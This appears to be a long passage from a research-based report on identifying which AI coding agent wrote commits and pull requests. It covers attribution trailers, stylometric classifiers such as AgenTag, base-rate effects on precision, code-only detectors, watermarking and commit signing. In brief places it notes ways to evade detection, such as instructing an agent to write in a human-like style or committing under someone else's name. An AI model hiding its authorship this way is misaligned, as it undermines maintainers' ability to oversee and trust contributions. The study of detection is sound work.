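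Claude Code can run other companies' models, so the trailer doesn't always mean that a Claude model wrote the change. With those models, the default trailer reads "Claude Code" in place of a model name, and a search that matches only the word "Claude" will count those commits too.

Cursor's agent adds a "Made with Cursor" trailer to commits and pull requests by default. Users can turn it off, and, according to the *Git* page of Cursor's documentation, enterprise administrators can turn it off for their whole organisation. But cloud agents add a separate co-author trailer that users could not disable, according to *Autonomous Commit Attribution*, an April 2026 thread on Cursor's forum. Another thread, *Attribution settings not working*, describes a bug that stops users from turning attribution off when they run Cursor inside the JetBrains or Zed editors.

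Cursor's defaults have also changed. In *Co-author added without consent and can't be turned off!?*, a user complains that Cursor began adding a co-author trailer in version 2.4.21. Claude Code also adds one by default.

Codex users can set the text of its commit trailer or leave it empty. Vaughan describes a configuration that credits Codex in automated pipelines and omits the credit when a developer is exploring. A search could then find one of a person's Codex commits but not another. Projects can also ask for their own wording, such as Linux's Assisted-by trailer, which a search for co-authors will miss.

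A vendor can quickly change the data by changing a default setting. Horikawa and colleagues note that Visual Studio Code's default for crediting Copilot changed in three consecutive releases. In April 2026, a change turned the trailer on even for inline completions. In *WTF*, the German technology site heise online reports that it tested version 1.118 after that change and found the default set to "chatAndAgent". The name suggests that this setting covered chat and agents but not completions.

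Users also complained that the editor credited Copilot when they had not used it. Rudra reports on the Linux news site It's FOSS that the developer who approved the original change apologised for turning the feature on without enough scrutiny. The fix, planned for version 1.119, set the default back to off and corrected the bug that had added the false credits. Commits made in the meantime keep their trailers unless someone rewrites the history, so a search for Copilot's name will still count them.

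## Recognising which agent wrote a pull request

An agent that leaves no mark on a pull request may still be recognisable by its habits. This matters most for Claude Code, Codex and Cursor because, according to *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), all or most of their pull requests come from the developer's own account.

### Five agents and 41 features

*Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (Ghaleb, 2026), published in January, was the first study of these habits. It used 33,580 pull requests from AIDev, all in repositories with more than 100 stars. Codex wrote 21,793 of them, Copilot 4,967, Devin 4,822, Cursor 1,540 and Claude Code 458.

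Ghaleb measured 53 features of each pull request and dropped 12 that largely repeated others. The remaining 41 included the length of the description, the number of files changed, the number of conditional statements in the new code and the hour of submission. Ghaleb then trained XGBoost, a program that builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. On pull requests held back from training, the classifier reached an F1 of 97.2%. That figure is an average weighted by each agent's number of pull requests, which masks poor performance on Claude Code, where the classifier identified only 57% of the 458 pull requests and attributed 137 to Devin.

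The January paper also ranked the features by how much they helped to recognise each agent. The most useful feature was the share of multi-line commit messages for Codex and Devin, and the length of the description for Copilot. Bullet points and links helped most with Cursor, and conditional statements and comments with Claude Code.

These rankings were easy to misread because they don't show whether an agent has more or less of a feature. The paper took Codex's result to mean that Codex writes detailed, multi-line messages. Ghaleb's analysis for a second system, AgenTag, published in August 2026, showed the opposite. Codex stands out for brevity, with a shorter description than another agent's in about seven out of eight comparisons. Cursor uses fewer bullet points than the others, not more. Trailers had also distorted the figures by adding lines to one-line messages. With trailers included,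 84% of Devin's messages had several lines, but without them only 28% did.

After these corrections, the typical habits were:

- Codex writes very short commit messages, with a median of 35 characters.
- Copilot starts 97% of its pull requests with a commit called "Initial plan", and 84% link to the issue they resolve.
- Devin often begins its messages with a conventional prefix such as "feat:" for a new feature.
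- Cursor writes plain descriptions with few headings.
- Claude Code writes a summary line followed by a bulleted list in 74% of its pull requests. Its median message has 231 characters, not counting the trailer.

*How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) studied nearly the same pull requests and also found that Cursor writes plain text and Devin follows naming conventions. It reports that Cursor is unusually polite, Claude Code uses more emojis, and Codex uses the most headings and lists. However, it counts headings and lists per 1,000 characters, which favours an agent with short descriptions.

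The January classifier attributes every pull request to one of the five agents, even if a person wrote it by hand. Ghaleb suggested that maintainers could use the classifier to flag likely AI-generated work, but could not test that use because the study contained no pull requests labelled as human.

### How AgenTag works

AgenTag drops the assumption that the agent must be a familiar one. It uses four inputs:

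- the title and description of the pull request
- the commit messages
- the lines of code that the pull request adds
- 41 behavioural features much like those in the January study

AgenTag first removes the marks that identify an agent. It deletes trailers, links to the tool's website and standard template text, then any remaining mention of an agent's name. This last step also deletes some words that don't refer to an agent, such as "cursor" in a description of a database.

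Pretrained language models then convert the text and code into lists of numbers, so that passages with similar content or style get similar numbers. AgenTag joins these lists to the behavioural features. A small neural network reduces the result to 128 numbers, which act as the pull request's coordinates on a map.

Ghaleb trained this network by contrastive learning, which moves pull requests by the same agent closer together on the map and pushes those by different agents apart. The standard formula for the error on one pull request, i, is:

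$$\ell_i=-\frac{1}{|P_i|}\sum_{p\in P_i}\log\frac{e^{s(i,p)/\tau}}{\sum_{a\neq i}e^{s(i,a)/\tau}}$$

Here s is the similarity of two pull requests, from −1 to 1. P_i is the set of other pull requests by the same agent in the current training batch, and a runs over all other pull requests in the batch. The constant τ controls how strongly differences in similarity count.

Suppose a batch contains two pull requests by Devin, with a similarity of 0.8, and one by Cursor, which has a similarity of 0.6 to the first Devin pull request. With τ at 0.1, the fraction for the first Devin pull request is 0.88 and the error is 0.13. If training lowers its similarity to Cursor's pull request to 0.2, the fraction rises to 0.998 and the error falls almost to zero.

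After training, AgenTag averages the positions of each agent's pull requests to find the agent's centre. It attributes a new pull request to the agent whose centre is most similar to it. If a pull request on the calendar library has a similarity of 0.94 to Copilot's centre and 0.34 to Devin's, AgenTag attributes it to Copilot.

AgenTag can also use this map to detect an unfamiliar agent. If the user sets a minimum similarity of 0.7 and the pull request's similarity to the closest centre is only 0.5, AgenTag treats the agent as unknown. To enrol a new agent, the user supplies ten of its pull requests, and AgenTag averages their positions to make another centre without retraining the network.

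### Results for known agents

Ghaleb first compared the inputs on a sample with at most 2,500 pull requests per agent. Cursor and Claude Code had fewer than that, so the sample included all of theirs.

| Input | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|
| Code changes | 0.589 |
| Commit messages | 0.771 |
| Title and description | 0.825 |
| Behavioural features | 0.847 |
| All text | 0.890 |
| All text and behavioural features | 0.909 |
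| All four inputs | 0.907 |

Adding code to the other inputs did not help. On the full dataset, text and behavioural features together reached a weighted F1 of 0.96 and a macro F1 of 0.84. Weighted F1 averages the agents' scores in proportion to their pull requests, so Codex has 65% of the weight and Claude Code 1.4%, while macro F1 weights all five agents equally. A classifier that labelled every pull request as Codex would have a weighted F1 of 0.51 but a macro F1 of 0.16.

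A project whose contributors mostly use Claude Code should expect an F1 much lower than 0.96, since the F1 for that agent was 0.56. XGBoost did about as well as AgenTag overall, with a weighted F1 of 0.954 and a macro F1 of 0.854. Contrastive learning adds little if the agent is certain to be one of the five.

Ghaleb also tested the text-only version on projects that were not in its training data, and macro F1 fell from 0.805 to 0.738. It fell further on programming languages that were not in the training data, to between 0.433 for HTML and 0.713 for Rust.

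### How much the marks contribute

To measure what the marks add, Ghaleb ran the text-only version with and without them.

| Agent | F1 without marks | F1 with marks |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 0.983 | 0.992 |
| Copilot | 0.971 | 0.985 |
| Devin | 0.878 | 0.945 |
| Cursor | 0.739 | 0.832 |
| Claude Code | 0.446 | 0.717 |
| Weighted average | 0.947 | 0.973 |

Removing the marks makes almost no difference to the scores for Codex and Copilot, but it lowers Claude Code's score by more than a third. Claude Code's score with the marks left in is also partly circular, because AIDev used those marks to find its pull requests, and a classifier that can read the trailer sees some of the same information.

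Copilot's high score without marks depends on what counts as a mark. AgenTag keeps the "Initial plan" commit as one of Copilot's habits. Horikawa and colleagues remove that line from the text for their word-based detector because they consider it a leftover signature. The line is also an unreliable clue, since it became much less common in Copilot's commits for part of 2026.

### Unfamiliar agents

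To test AgenTag on unfamiliar agents, Ghaleb trained it on four agents and held back the fifth, repeating this for each agent in turn. AgenTag distinguished the four known agents from the unfamiliar one with a mean ROC AUC of 0.837, compared with 0.756 without contrastive learning.

Devin was the easiest agent to recognise as unfamiliar, with a score of 0.906, and Codex was among the hardest. Codex's pull requests normally make up most of the training data, and Ghaleb suggests that a map fitted mainly to them makes Codex's work look familiar.

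Enrolling the missing agent from ten examples gave a macro F1 of 0.674 across all five agents, well below the 0.840 that AgenTag reached with full training data. The new agent's F1 averaged 0.551. A version without contrastive learning raised that to 0.612, partly by labelling other agents' pull requests as the new agent's, but its macro F1 was only 0.595.

These tests included no human-written pull requests. Ghaleb trained a separate model to distinguish agents from people, so the study does not show how often both models would classify the same pull request correctly.

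### Separating agents from people

AIDev includes 6,618 pull requests labelled human. Ghaleb retrieved the commits for 6,403 of them and trained the second model on equal numbers of agent and human pull requests. The model reached an F1 of 0.89 with all inputs, 0.85 with the title and description alone, and 0.65 with code alone.

Some of that success might have come from differences between projects, because AIDev's human pull requests came from more popular repositories. Ghaleb therefore repeated the text-only test within 810 repositories that contained both kinds of pull request, and kept the training and test repositories separate. F1 fell to 0.81, so most of the success seems to come from the writing.

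The human labels contain errors. Ghaleb found explicit AI marks, such as a trailer naming an agent or a link to an agent's session, in 334 of the 6,618 pull requests labelled human, or 5.0%. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* excludes pull requests with an agent's mark from its human group, but this cannot remove unmarked agent work.

The classifier, which had no access to the marks, tended to give these pull requests high scores. It rated 87 of the human pull requests as more than 90% likely to be an agent's work, and 39.1% of those had explicit marks. The rest may include both undisclosed agent work and work by people who write in a similar style.

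Ghaleb read the 40 pull requests with the highest scores. Fourteen disclosed AI use, another 16 had the structured templates and commit style typical of agents, and Ghaleb considered the remaining ten inconclusive. Projects often supply their own templates, so a neat description is weak evidence that an agent wrote the pull request.

### Why text reveals more than code

Code style is a good way to recognise human programmers. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues, 2025) lists earlier studies that identified who wrote a contest program, out of 1,600 people, with 92% and 96% accuracy. For agents, Ghaleb tried four ways of representing code, and none identified the agent with an F1 above 0.59.

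Horikawa and colleagues found a similar pattern when they separated agents' commits from people's. A detector based on the words in commit messages had a ROC AUC of 0.859, compared with 0.716 for the same method applied to code.

Ghaleb's explanation is that AI companies optimise agents to produce conventional code. Agents also work inside existing projects, where they are expected to match the surrounding style. A three-line leap-year fix leaves little room for an agent's own style, but its description can have any length, tone or layout. Different agents may also run on the same model, in which case their code could be very similar even if each product has its own instructions for writing descriptions.

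Other experiments show that code can identify the underlying model when there is enough of it:

- Bisztray and colleagues traced C programs to one of five models with 95.4% accuracy.
- Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript*, reached 95.8% among five closely related OpenAI models and 88.5% among 20 models from several companies. Accuracy among the five was still about 90% after a tool had shortened the names in the code.
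- Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Code Fingerprints*, separated four models with an F1 of 92.9% on programming tasks absent from the training data.

In all three studies, the models wrote complete programs on request, which are much easier to analyse than small edits to someone else's file. The researchers also trained their code-reading models for the task. Ghaleb used the code encoders without further training and gave them at most 4,000 characters, acknowledging that this may understate the value of code.

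Ordinary language helped even in these experiments, where F1 rose from 92.9% to 98.4% when Guo and colleagues let the models include comments. Comments helped even more when the programming language was new to the classifier. After training on C, Go and Java, it identified the source of Python programs with 69.7% accuracy without comments and 93.5% with them.

### How reliable attribution is in practice

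Ghaleb concludes that pull requests can be reliably attributed to the coding agents that wrote them. The results support this for Codex and Copilot, provided the pull request comes from one of the five agents. But Copilot already opens pull requests from its own account, so recognising its style adds little. Attribution would be more useful for agents like Claude Code, which usually works from a developer's account and whose marks users can switch off, but Claude Code is the agent AgenTag recognises least well.

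Five agents are a small part of the field, since the rules Robbes and colleagues used to count adoption covered 63. The ROC AUC of 0.837 for unfamiliar agents is good enough for choosing which pull requests to examine more closely, as Ghaleb recommends, but not for deciding who wrote them. The test against human work was balanced, so it doesn't measure precision at realistic proportions of agent and human work. Horikawa and colleagues found that precision at such proportions was at most 0.332 for individual commits.

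The labels are also a problem because every Claude Code pull request in the data comes from someone who left the trailer on. Deleting the trailer afterwards does not reproduce what someone trying to hide the agent would submit, since that person might also rewrite the description or tell the agent to keep its messages short. Ghaleb notes that a line in the agent's instruction file could ask for a plain, human-like style, but did not test how much this would reduce accuracy.

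Agents' habits also change over time, even when no one is trying to hide them. When Ghaleb trained the text-only version on the earliest 70% of the pull requests and tested it on the rest, F1 fell to 0.65 for Cursor and 0.43 for Claude Code, although the dataset covers only about seven months. By December 2026 the newest examples were 16 months old, so anyone using AgenTag would need to retrain and test it on recent pull requests.

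## Separating unmarked agent commits from human ones

A detector can use a pull request's title, description and often several commits. A single commit has only a message and a set of changes, and some commits never belong to a pull request. In an October 2026 study of 7,837,946 commits from 1,226 GitHub repositories, Horikawa and colleagues tested whether the message and changes are enough to recognise an agent's work without its identifying marks.

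### How the test worked

The researchers chose established repositories, each created before 29 March 2020, with at least 100 stars and at least one pull request from an agent. They collected commits from three 15-month periods. The first ended just before GitHub previewed Copilot in June 2021. The second covered late 2023 and 2024, when developers had AI assistants but hardly any agents. The third ran from June 2025 to August 2026.

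The researchers labelled commits by the marks that agents leave. Copilot, Cursor, Devin and Google's agent Jules commit from known accounts, and a trailer in the commit message identifies Claude Code. They found 141,034 commits by Claude Code, 27,179 by Copilot and 1,548 by the other three. Codex is missing because these rules don't recognise its commits. After filtering out ordinary bots, the researchers labelled all remaining commits human.

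Next they removed the marks, much as AgenTag does, and replaced any remaining tool names with a placeholder.

They then trained two main kinds of detector. The first used XGBoost, the decision-tree program that Ghaleb also used, on 32 numbers describing each commit, such as message length and lines changed per file. The second used TF-IDF, which represents a commit by its words and gives more weight to those that are rare in other commits. A simple statistical model then added up the evidence from all the words. The researchers tested every detector on repositories absent from its training data, so it could not succeed by learning the habits of particular projects. They converted scores into yes-or-no answers using the cut-off that gave the best F1 on separate validation data.

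The results below come from 2,704,768 commits from the last period, 5.9% of them by agents.

| Detector and input | ROC AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF, message and code change | 0.859 | 0.332 | 0.497 |
| TF-IDF, message only | 0.859 | 0.320 | 0.534 |
| TF-IDF, code change only | 0.716 | 0.146 | 0.388 |
| XGBoost, 32 features | 0.792 | 0.184 | 0.473 |

TF-IDF ranks commits just as well from the message alone as from the message and the code change together.

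General-purpose language models did not do much better. On a balanced sample of 4,000 commits, OpenAI's gpt-6-sol reached a ROC AUC of 0.802 after seeing 16 labelled examples, compared with 0.783 for XGBoost. CodeBERT, a small language model pretrained on code, had the best result on the sample, 0.852, when given only the commit message. Its score fell to 0.589 when it was given only the code change.

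### Long messages and large changes

The detectors rely mostly on length. In the typical project, Claude Code's median commit message has 73 words, compared with 10 for humans. A baseline that used only the number of words in the message, lines changed and files changed reached a ROC AUC of 0.789, almost the same as the 0.792 XGBoost reached with all 32 features. Removing the features that describe the message lowered XGBoost's score to 0.645, while removing any other group made hardly any difference.

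Horikawa and colleagues then tested how well agent and human commits could be told apart without relying on size. They paired each agent commit with a human commit from the same repository, month and programming language. Both commits also had to fall in the same size ranges, such as 11 to 50 words in the message and 11 to 100 changed lines.

On these pairs, XGBoost's ROC AUC for Claude Code fell from 0.786 to 0.543, barely better than guessing, and TF-IDF's fell from 0.860 to 0.600. Copilot remained easier to recognise, at 0.692 with XGBoost and 0.737 with TF-IDF. Using only the code change, TF-IDF was close to guessing for both agents, at 0.533 for Claude Code and 0.545 for Copilot.

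These detectors are therefore likely to flag people who explain their work at length or submit large changes.

### The effect of the base rate

Suppose a project receives 1,000 commits, and 59 of them are agent work, as in the study. The best detector has a recall of 0.497, so it catches about 29 of the 59. Its precision is 0.332, so those 29 are about a third of the commits it flags. The rest are about 59 of the project's 941 human commits, which is a false alarm rate of about 6.3%.

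That rate sounds low, but there are 16 human commits for every agent commit. The general formula is:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{r\,b}{r\,b+f\,(1-b)}$$

Here b is the base rate, r is the recall and f is the false alarm rate. The next table varies b and holds r and f fixed. All counts are per 1,000 commits.

| Share of commits from agents | Agent commits flagged | Human commits flagged | Precision | Agent share of unflagged commits |
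|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 62 | 0.07 | 0.5% |
| 5.9% | 29 | 59 | 0.33 | 3% |
| 25% | 124 | 47 | 0.73 | 15% |
| 50% | 249 | 31 | 0.89 | 35% |

If agents wrote half of all commits, the same detector would have a precision of about 0.89. A flag becomes stronger evidence of agent authorship as agent use grows, even if the detector hasn't improved. But a missing flag becomes weaker evidence of human authorship, because more than a third of the unflagged commits would be agent work.

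Something similar happened in the study's own data. The researchers trained XGBoost on commits from June 2025 and tested it, unchanged, on commits from the following months. Precision rose from 0.028 to 0.320 as Claude Code's share of the test commits grew from 0.3% to 10.8%. Recall never exceeded 0.091 in any month, so the detector still missed more than nine in ten Claude Code commits.

XGBoost separated Devin's commits from human ones better than it did any other agent's, with a ROC AUC of 0.904 and a recall of 0.730. But its precision for Devin was below 0.001, because the dataset has only 75 Devin commits and more than 2.5 million human ones.

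A stricter cut-off doesn't solve the problem. Of the 1% of commits that XGBoost scored highest, only 31.6% were agent work, and these made up just 5.3% of all agent commits. Horikawa and colleagues conclude that maintainers can use the scores to decide which commits to review first, but not to establish who wrote them. That seems right, particularly where a mistake would mean falsely accusing a contributor of hiding their use of an agent.

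Some common measures, such as weighted F1, hide low precision. The detector with a precision of 0.332 has a weighted F1 of 0.919 because human commits make up most of the average.

### What the "human" label means

In this dataset, "human" means only that the researchers found no mark of an agent. Ana's leap-year fix would count as human if she had Claude Code write it with the trailer switched off. If the detector flagged that commit, the study would wrongly record a false alarm.

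Nobody knows how many of the commits counted as human are really unmarked agent work. If 5% of the 941 human commits in the example were, and the detector caught half of those, about 23 of the 59 false alarms would be correct detections, and the true precision would be 0.60 instead of 0.33. Horikawa and colleagues plan to inspect the highest-scoring human commits by hand, which would give a better estimate. For now, they say the direction of the error is unknown. Unmarked agent commits may differ from the marked ones that the detector learned from, and it may miss more of them.

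Human commits have also grown across the three periods. The median message went from 7 words to 8 and then 9, and the median change went from 16 lines to 21. These increases are small, but the detectors rely mainly on message length. XGBoost's ROC AUC was 0.841 when the human commits used for comparison predated agents, but 0.792 when they came from the same period as the agent commits.

The study can't show why people's commits have grown. Some developers may use AI to write their messages, or may have picked up the style from agents' work. Some of the "human" commits may also be unmarked agent commits. Whatever the cause, comparing today's agent commits with people's commits from 2021 would exaggerate how much agents and people differ now.

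### Unfamiliar agents and later months

Like Ghaleb, Horikawa and colleagues tested detection of unfamiliar agents by leaving one agent at a time out of training. They also left out every repository in which that agent appeared. XGBoost's ROC AUC was 0.702 for Claude Code and 0.706 for Copilot. TF-IDF did worse, with 0.524 for Claude Code and 0.630 for Copilot. The words that identify one agent evidently help little in identifying another, while long messages and large changes are shared by more agents.

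The cut-off caused a bigger problem than the ranking. XGBoost found only 0.5% of Claude Code's commits when it used the cut-off chosen for familiar agents. Someone who applied that cut-off to a project full of Claude Code commits might conclude that the project hardly used agents.

The detector did well when tested on Cursor, Devin and Jules as unseen agents, with ROC AUCs of at least 0.893, but these figures are based on few commits. Claude Code dominated the training data in those tests, so the detector may have learned from its long commit messages to identify the other agents by message length.

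Even a familiar agent can become harder to recognise. The XGBoost detector trained on commits from June 2025 had a ROC AUC of 0.83 for Copilot in July 2025. This fell to 0.61 by May 2026, then recovered to 0.78 in August 2026 without retraining. Versions trained on more recent commits dipped in the same months, which suggests that the commits had changed. A likely reason is that fewer of Copilot's commits kept the text that squash merges usually leave in them.

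Retraining helped with Claude Code. TF-IDF trained only on June 2025 fell from 0.733 in July 2025 to 0.631 in August 2026, but a version trained on all months up to July 2026 reached 0.801. Training on more months brought no clear improvement for Copilot. For anyone using a detector to measure agent activity over time, a change in how a project merges pull requests could look like a fall in agent use.

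### Detectors that read only code

Researchers began trying to recognise AI-written code before agents could write commits. *Is this Snippet Written by ChatGPT?* (2023) introduced GPTSniffer, a version of CodeBERT trained on human code from GitHub and code from ChatGPT. It classifies one snippet at a time.

DetectCodeGPT, introduced in *Between Lines of Code* (2024), detects machine-written code without labelled examples. It builds on the idea that machine-written text is unusually predictable to a language model, and that small alterations make it less so. DetectCodeGPT inserts spaces and line breaks into the code, then measures the change in predictability. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) tested seven detectors designed for ordinary prose and found that they performed poorly on code because its grammar and structure are different.

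More recent tests check whether detectors work on code unlike their training data. For *AICD Bench*, Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026) assembled two million code samples from people and 77 models. In one test, they trained detectors on solutions to algorithm problems in Python, Java and C++, then evaluated them on a mixture that also included research code, general-purpose software and other languages.

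The best trained detector had a macro F1 (the average of its F1 scores on human and AI code) of 43.1%, below the 45.7% expected from random guessing. The detectors averaged 63% on familiar languages and kinds of program, but only 20% on new kinds of program, even in familiar languages. The most accurate method tested was asking Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, to reason about each sample. It scored 62.3% on a twentieth of the data.

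The detectors mostly erred by labelling human code as AI. Every detector mislabelled some of the same human samples, but no AI sample was missed by all of them. Orel and colleagues read some of these human samples and found no consistent signs of AI style. The code just differed from the human code in the training data.

Other training methods can narrow this gap. In *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, an entry in a research competition on a similar problem, Chauhan and Nur (2026) trained a code model to rely less on the names in a program and on the coding style of any one AI model. Its macro F1 was 0.993 on validation data and 0.845 on the test data, which included new languages and kinds of program. The test score was still far better than guessing, but the competition's samples were simpler than most commits. According to *FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026), each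 sample was either entirely human-written or entirely machine-written, and about 457,000 of the 500,000 training samples were in Python.

Commits usually change part of a file that other people wrote. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Files*, designed a detector for such mixtures. They made two versions of one small code model, training one on AI-written files and the other on human files. Both versions then estimate how likely each token in a new file is, given the code before it. A token is a word, symbol or piece of a word. Its score is:

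$$s_t=\log p_{\text{AI}}(x_t)-\log p_{\text{human}}(x_t)$$

If the AI version gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the human version gives it 0.3, the score is log 2, or about 0.69. If both give it 0.99, the score is 0. Subtracting the log probabilities stops predictable tokens, such as closing brackets, from counting as evidence of AI. Further models combine the scores within lines and blocks of code, so the detector can locate the part of a file that looks AI-written.

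Xu and colleagues tested the new detector on 11,773 files containing AI code and 2,541 human files. At a cut-off that falsely flagged 1% of human files, it found 48.4% of the AI files on average. DetectCodeGPT did little better than chance on the same files, with a ROC AUC of 0.518. On another 19,445 files from repositories created before 2022, the new detector falsely flagged between 0.55% and 0.81%.

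These error rates are much lower than those for commits. If 59 of 1,000 files contained AI code, the detector would flag about 29 of them and nine human files, a precision of 0.75. But in three of the six test settings, AI had written the whole file, and those were the easiest, with macro F1 above 83%. In the setting most like a small bug fix, where AI had only filled gaps inside a human file, macro F1 was 50.4%, compared with 39.8% for labelling everything human.

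If human code has been changing, as human commits have, a detector with a low false alarm rate on code from before 2022 may have a higher rate on code people write today.

A user who wants to avoid detection can lower the accuracy of most of these detectors, as Orel, Paul and colleagues (2025) found in *Droid*.

### Watermarks in generated code

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that an AI company adds to a model's text as the model produces it. Anyone testing for one normally needs the company's secret key, but does not have to judge the text's style.

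*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) describes a well-known watermarking method. A language model writes one token at a time, and before each choice it scores every token in its vocabulary. The watermark seeds a random number generator with the preceding tokens and uses it to mark a fixed share of the vocabulary as green. The model then adds a small bonus to each green token's score. The green list changes from one position to the next, so the model doesn't favour the same words throughout, and readers are unlikely to notice the watermark.

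The tester recreates the green list at each position and counts how many of the tokens are green. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the formula for comparing the count with chance:

$$z=\frac{g-\gamma T}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)T}}$$

T is the number of tokens, g is the number of green ones, and γ is the share of the vocabulary that is green. If γ is one half, a 200-token text without a watermark would have about 100 green tokens. If 130 are green, z is 4.2, and only about one in 90,000 unmarked texts would score that high.

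Detection depends heavily on the length of the text. If a text has only 40 tokens and the same proportion, 26, are green, z is 1.9, a score reached by chance about once in 35 times. Some settings produce a stronger pattern. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* reports an average z above 5 from as few as 35 tokens with a generation method that compares several possible continuations.

Code poses a further difficulty because many of its tokens have only one sensible value. After "for i in range", for example, a Python program needs an opening bracket, and a bonus large enough to change that token would break the program. Researchers call such positions low-entropy because the model has little choice there.

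Suppose that 160 of the 200 tokens in a function are forced in this way. About 80 of them will be green by chance. If the other 40 include the usual 26 green ones, the total is 106, and z falls to 0.8. Unmarked text would score that high about one time in five, so the result doesn't establish that the function is watermarked.

A stronger bonus might damage the code, and a weaker one would be even harder to detect. *Who Wrote this Code?* (2023) describes this dilemma and proposes SWEET, a method that marks and tests only tokens with enough entropy. In the example, SWEET would ignore the 160 forced tokens, and z would rise from 0.8 to 1.9. That is still weak evidence, because a short function contains too few free choices.

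Later methods are designed to get more watermark signal from each choice. *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* (2025) reports high detection accuracy on low-entropy text with little loss of quality. Edits are another problem, since reviewers often ask for changes before they merge code. According to *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (2026), an existing scheme works on low-entropy text if a large enough block remains unchanged. Schemes that survive scattered edits have needed more entropy or extra assumptions.

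Watermarks are now in commercial use. *How Claude’s text watermark works* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Claude's version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. When several words would do equally well, a model normally picks one using a random number. With the watermark, a secret key and the last few words determine the choice instead. Someone with the key can check whether a text matches the choices Claude would have made.

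Anthropic says code generally carries less of the watermark than other text, because code often has to be exact. Comments give the model more freedom and can carry the watermark. European rules don't require a watermark in either, since the European Commission (2026) has excluded both from the marking duty.

Commit messages are ordinary prose, but they are too short for a reliable watermark test. The EU's code of practice asks for watermarks only in free-form text of more than 200 tokens, according to the law firm Freshfields, and Claude Code's median message is 73 words, probably about half that length. Anthropic watermarks all text from supported models, so a message may still contain a watermark.

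Unlike a trailer, a watermark in the code that is strong enough to detect would survive a squash merge that discards the original commit messages.

According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, even a detected watermark shows only that Claude may have processed the text, perhaps just to edit or translate it. A missing watermark doesn't show that a person wrote the text. Anthropic's test also can't recognise code from an OpenAI or Google model, because each company has its own key.

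Most open-source maintainers can't run Anthropic's detector. In early December 2026, it was in private preview for groups such as regulators, journalists and independent researchers, and for some businesses that have to check their own output. Anthropic plans to widen access.

Without the key, it is hard even to show that a model uses a watermark. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) tried a published method on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked. The method has the model choose between similar words many times and checks for preferences that depend on the preceding text. None of the first ten versions of the test found a watermark.

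A redesigned test found a shift in Claude's choices. But Claude had refused 44% of the requests, and more often for some preceding texts than for others, which broke a condition Desyatirikov had set in advance. A different model with no watermark also showed a shift of the same size. The verdict under the test plan was therefore "inconclusive", even with thousands of responses to prompts designed for the test, and a maintainer with one finished commit has far less data.

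## What a commit signature proves

Checking a commit signature shows mathematically, rather than by guessing from style, whether a particular key signed a particular commit. Whether this helps identify an agent depends on who, or what, can use the key.

### How signing works

The signer first creates a pair of keys. The private key makes signatures and has to stay secret. The public key can only check them, so the signer can publish it.

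When Ana commits her leap-year fix, Git assembles a short text record. With a signature it looks roughly like this:

```
tree 9c1e...
parent 41b7...
author Ana <ana@example.org>
committer Ana <ana@example.org>
gpgsig -----BEGIN SSH SIGNATURE-----
 (the signature)
 -----END SSH SIGNATURE-----

Fix crash on 29 February

Co-Authored-By: Claude <noreply@anthropic.com>
```

The "tree" line is a hash that stands for all the project's files, and the "parent" line is the ID of the previous commit. Git passes everything except the signature to a signing program, which computes the signature with Ana's private key. Git then inserts the result above the message. If anyone changes a file, a name or a word of the message, the signature no longer matches. (The Signed-off-by trailer, despite its name, is plain text and involves no key.)

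Git accepts three kinds of signature. The oldest and most common uses GPG, an encryption program whose keys can expire or be revoked. SSH signatures are simpler to set up because many developers can sign with the SSH key they already use to log in to GitHub. S/MIME signatures rely on a certificate, usually from an employer.

Ana uploads her public key to her GitHub account so that GitHub can check her GPG or SSH signatures. GitHub tests each signature against the key and compares the committer's email address with the account. If both checks succeed, the commit gets a "Verified" badge. Many signatures fail for reasons other than tampering. *Analysis of Commit Signing on Github* (Shittu, Sadik and colleagues, 2026) found that 12.5% of signatures made outside GitHub's website failed the check. In nearly three quarters of those cases, nobody had uploaded the key to a GitHub account.

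According to GitHub's *About commit signature verification*, a verified commit stays verified permanently, even if its signer later revokes the key. If a thief signs a commit with Ana's key and pushes it before she notices the theft, revoking the key won't remove the commit's verified badge.

### Why an unsigned name can belong to anyone

*On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (Sharma and Kancherla, 2025) describes how to commit under somebody else's name. The impersonator copies the victim's name and email address from a public commit, enters them in Git's settings, and commits as usual. GitHub matches the address to the victim's account and shows the victim as the author. In 2021, attackers used this method to push malicious commits to PHP's source code.

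The impersonator still needs permission to push to the repository, or a maintainer who will merge the pull request. GitHub records which account pushed a commit, but a mismatch between that account and the author is too common to be suspicious. *Attributing Open-Source Contributions is Critical but Difficult* (Holtgrave, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) found that the pusher, committer and author were the same account in only 30.1% of 437,211 pushed commits. Bots, mirrored projects and ordinary code review cause many of the mismatches.

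Anyone can commit under an agent's name in the same way. One of the researchers pushed a commit as Dependabot, GitHub's bot for updating dependencies, and GitHub displayed it just like the bot's real commits.

By default, GitHub shows no badge on an unsigned commit, so readers get no warning. A user can change this by turning on vigilant mode, which GitHub introduced in 2021. The table shows what changes if Ana turns it on.

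| Commit | Default badge | Badge with vigilant mode |
|---|---|---|
| Ana writes and signs it | Verified | Verified |
| It names Ana as author, and nobody signs it | None | Unverified |
| It names Ana as author, and another committer signs it | Verified | Partially verified |

The last row matters most for attribution. A signature comes from the committer, so by default a commit can have a "Verified" badge beside the name of an author who never saw it. Vigilant mode flags such commits, but it also labels as "Unverified" all the genuine commits Ana made before she began signing.

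Even a badge that names the right person depends on control of an email address. Holtgrave and colleagues found 4,107 unregistered domains in contributors' email addresses. Someone who registered one of these domains could receive its mail, verify the old address on GitHub, and sign new commits under that address.

### Signing with a login instead of a stored key

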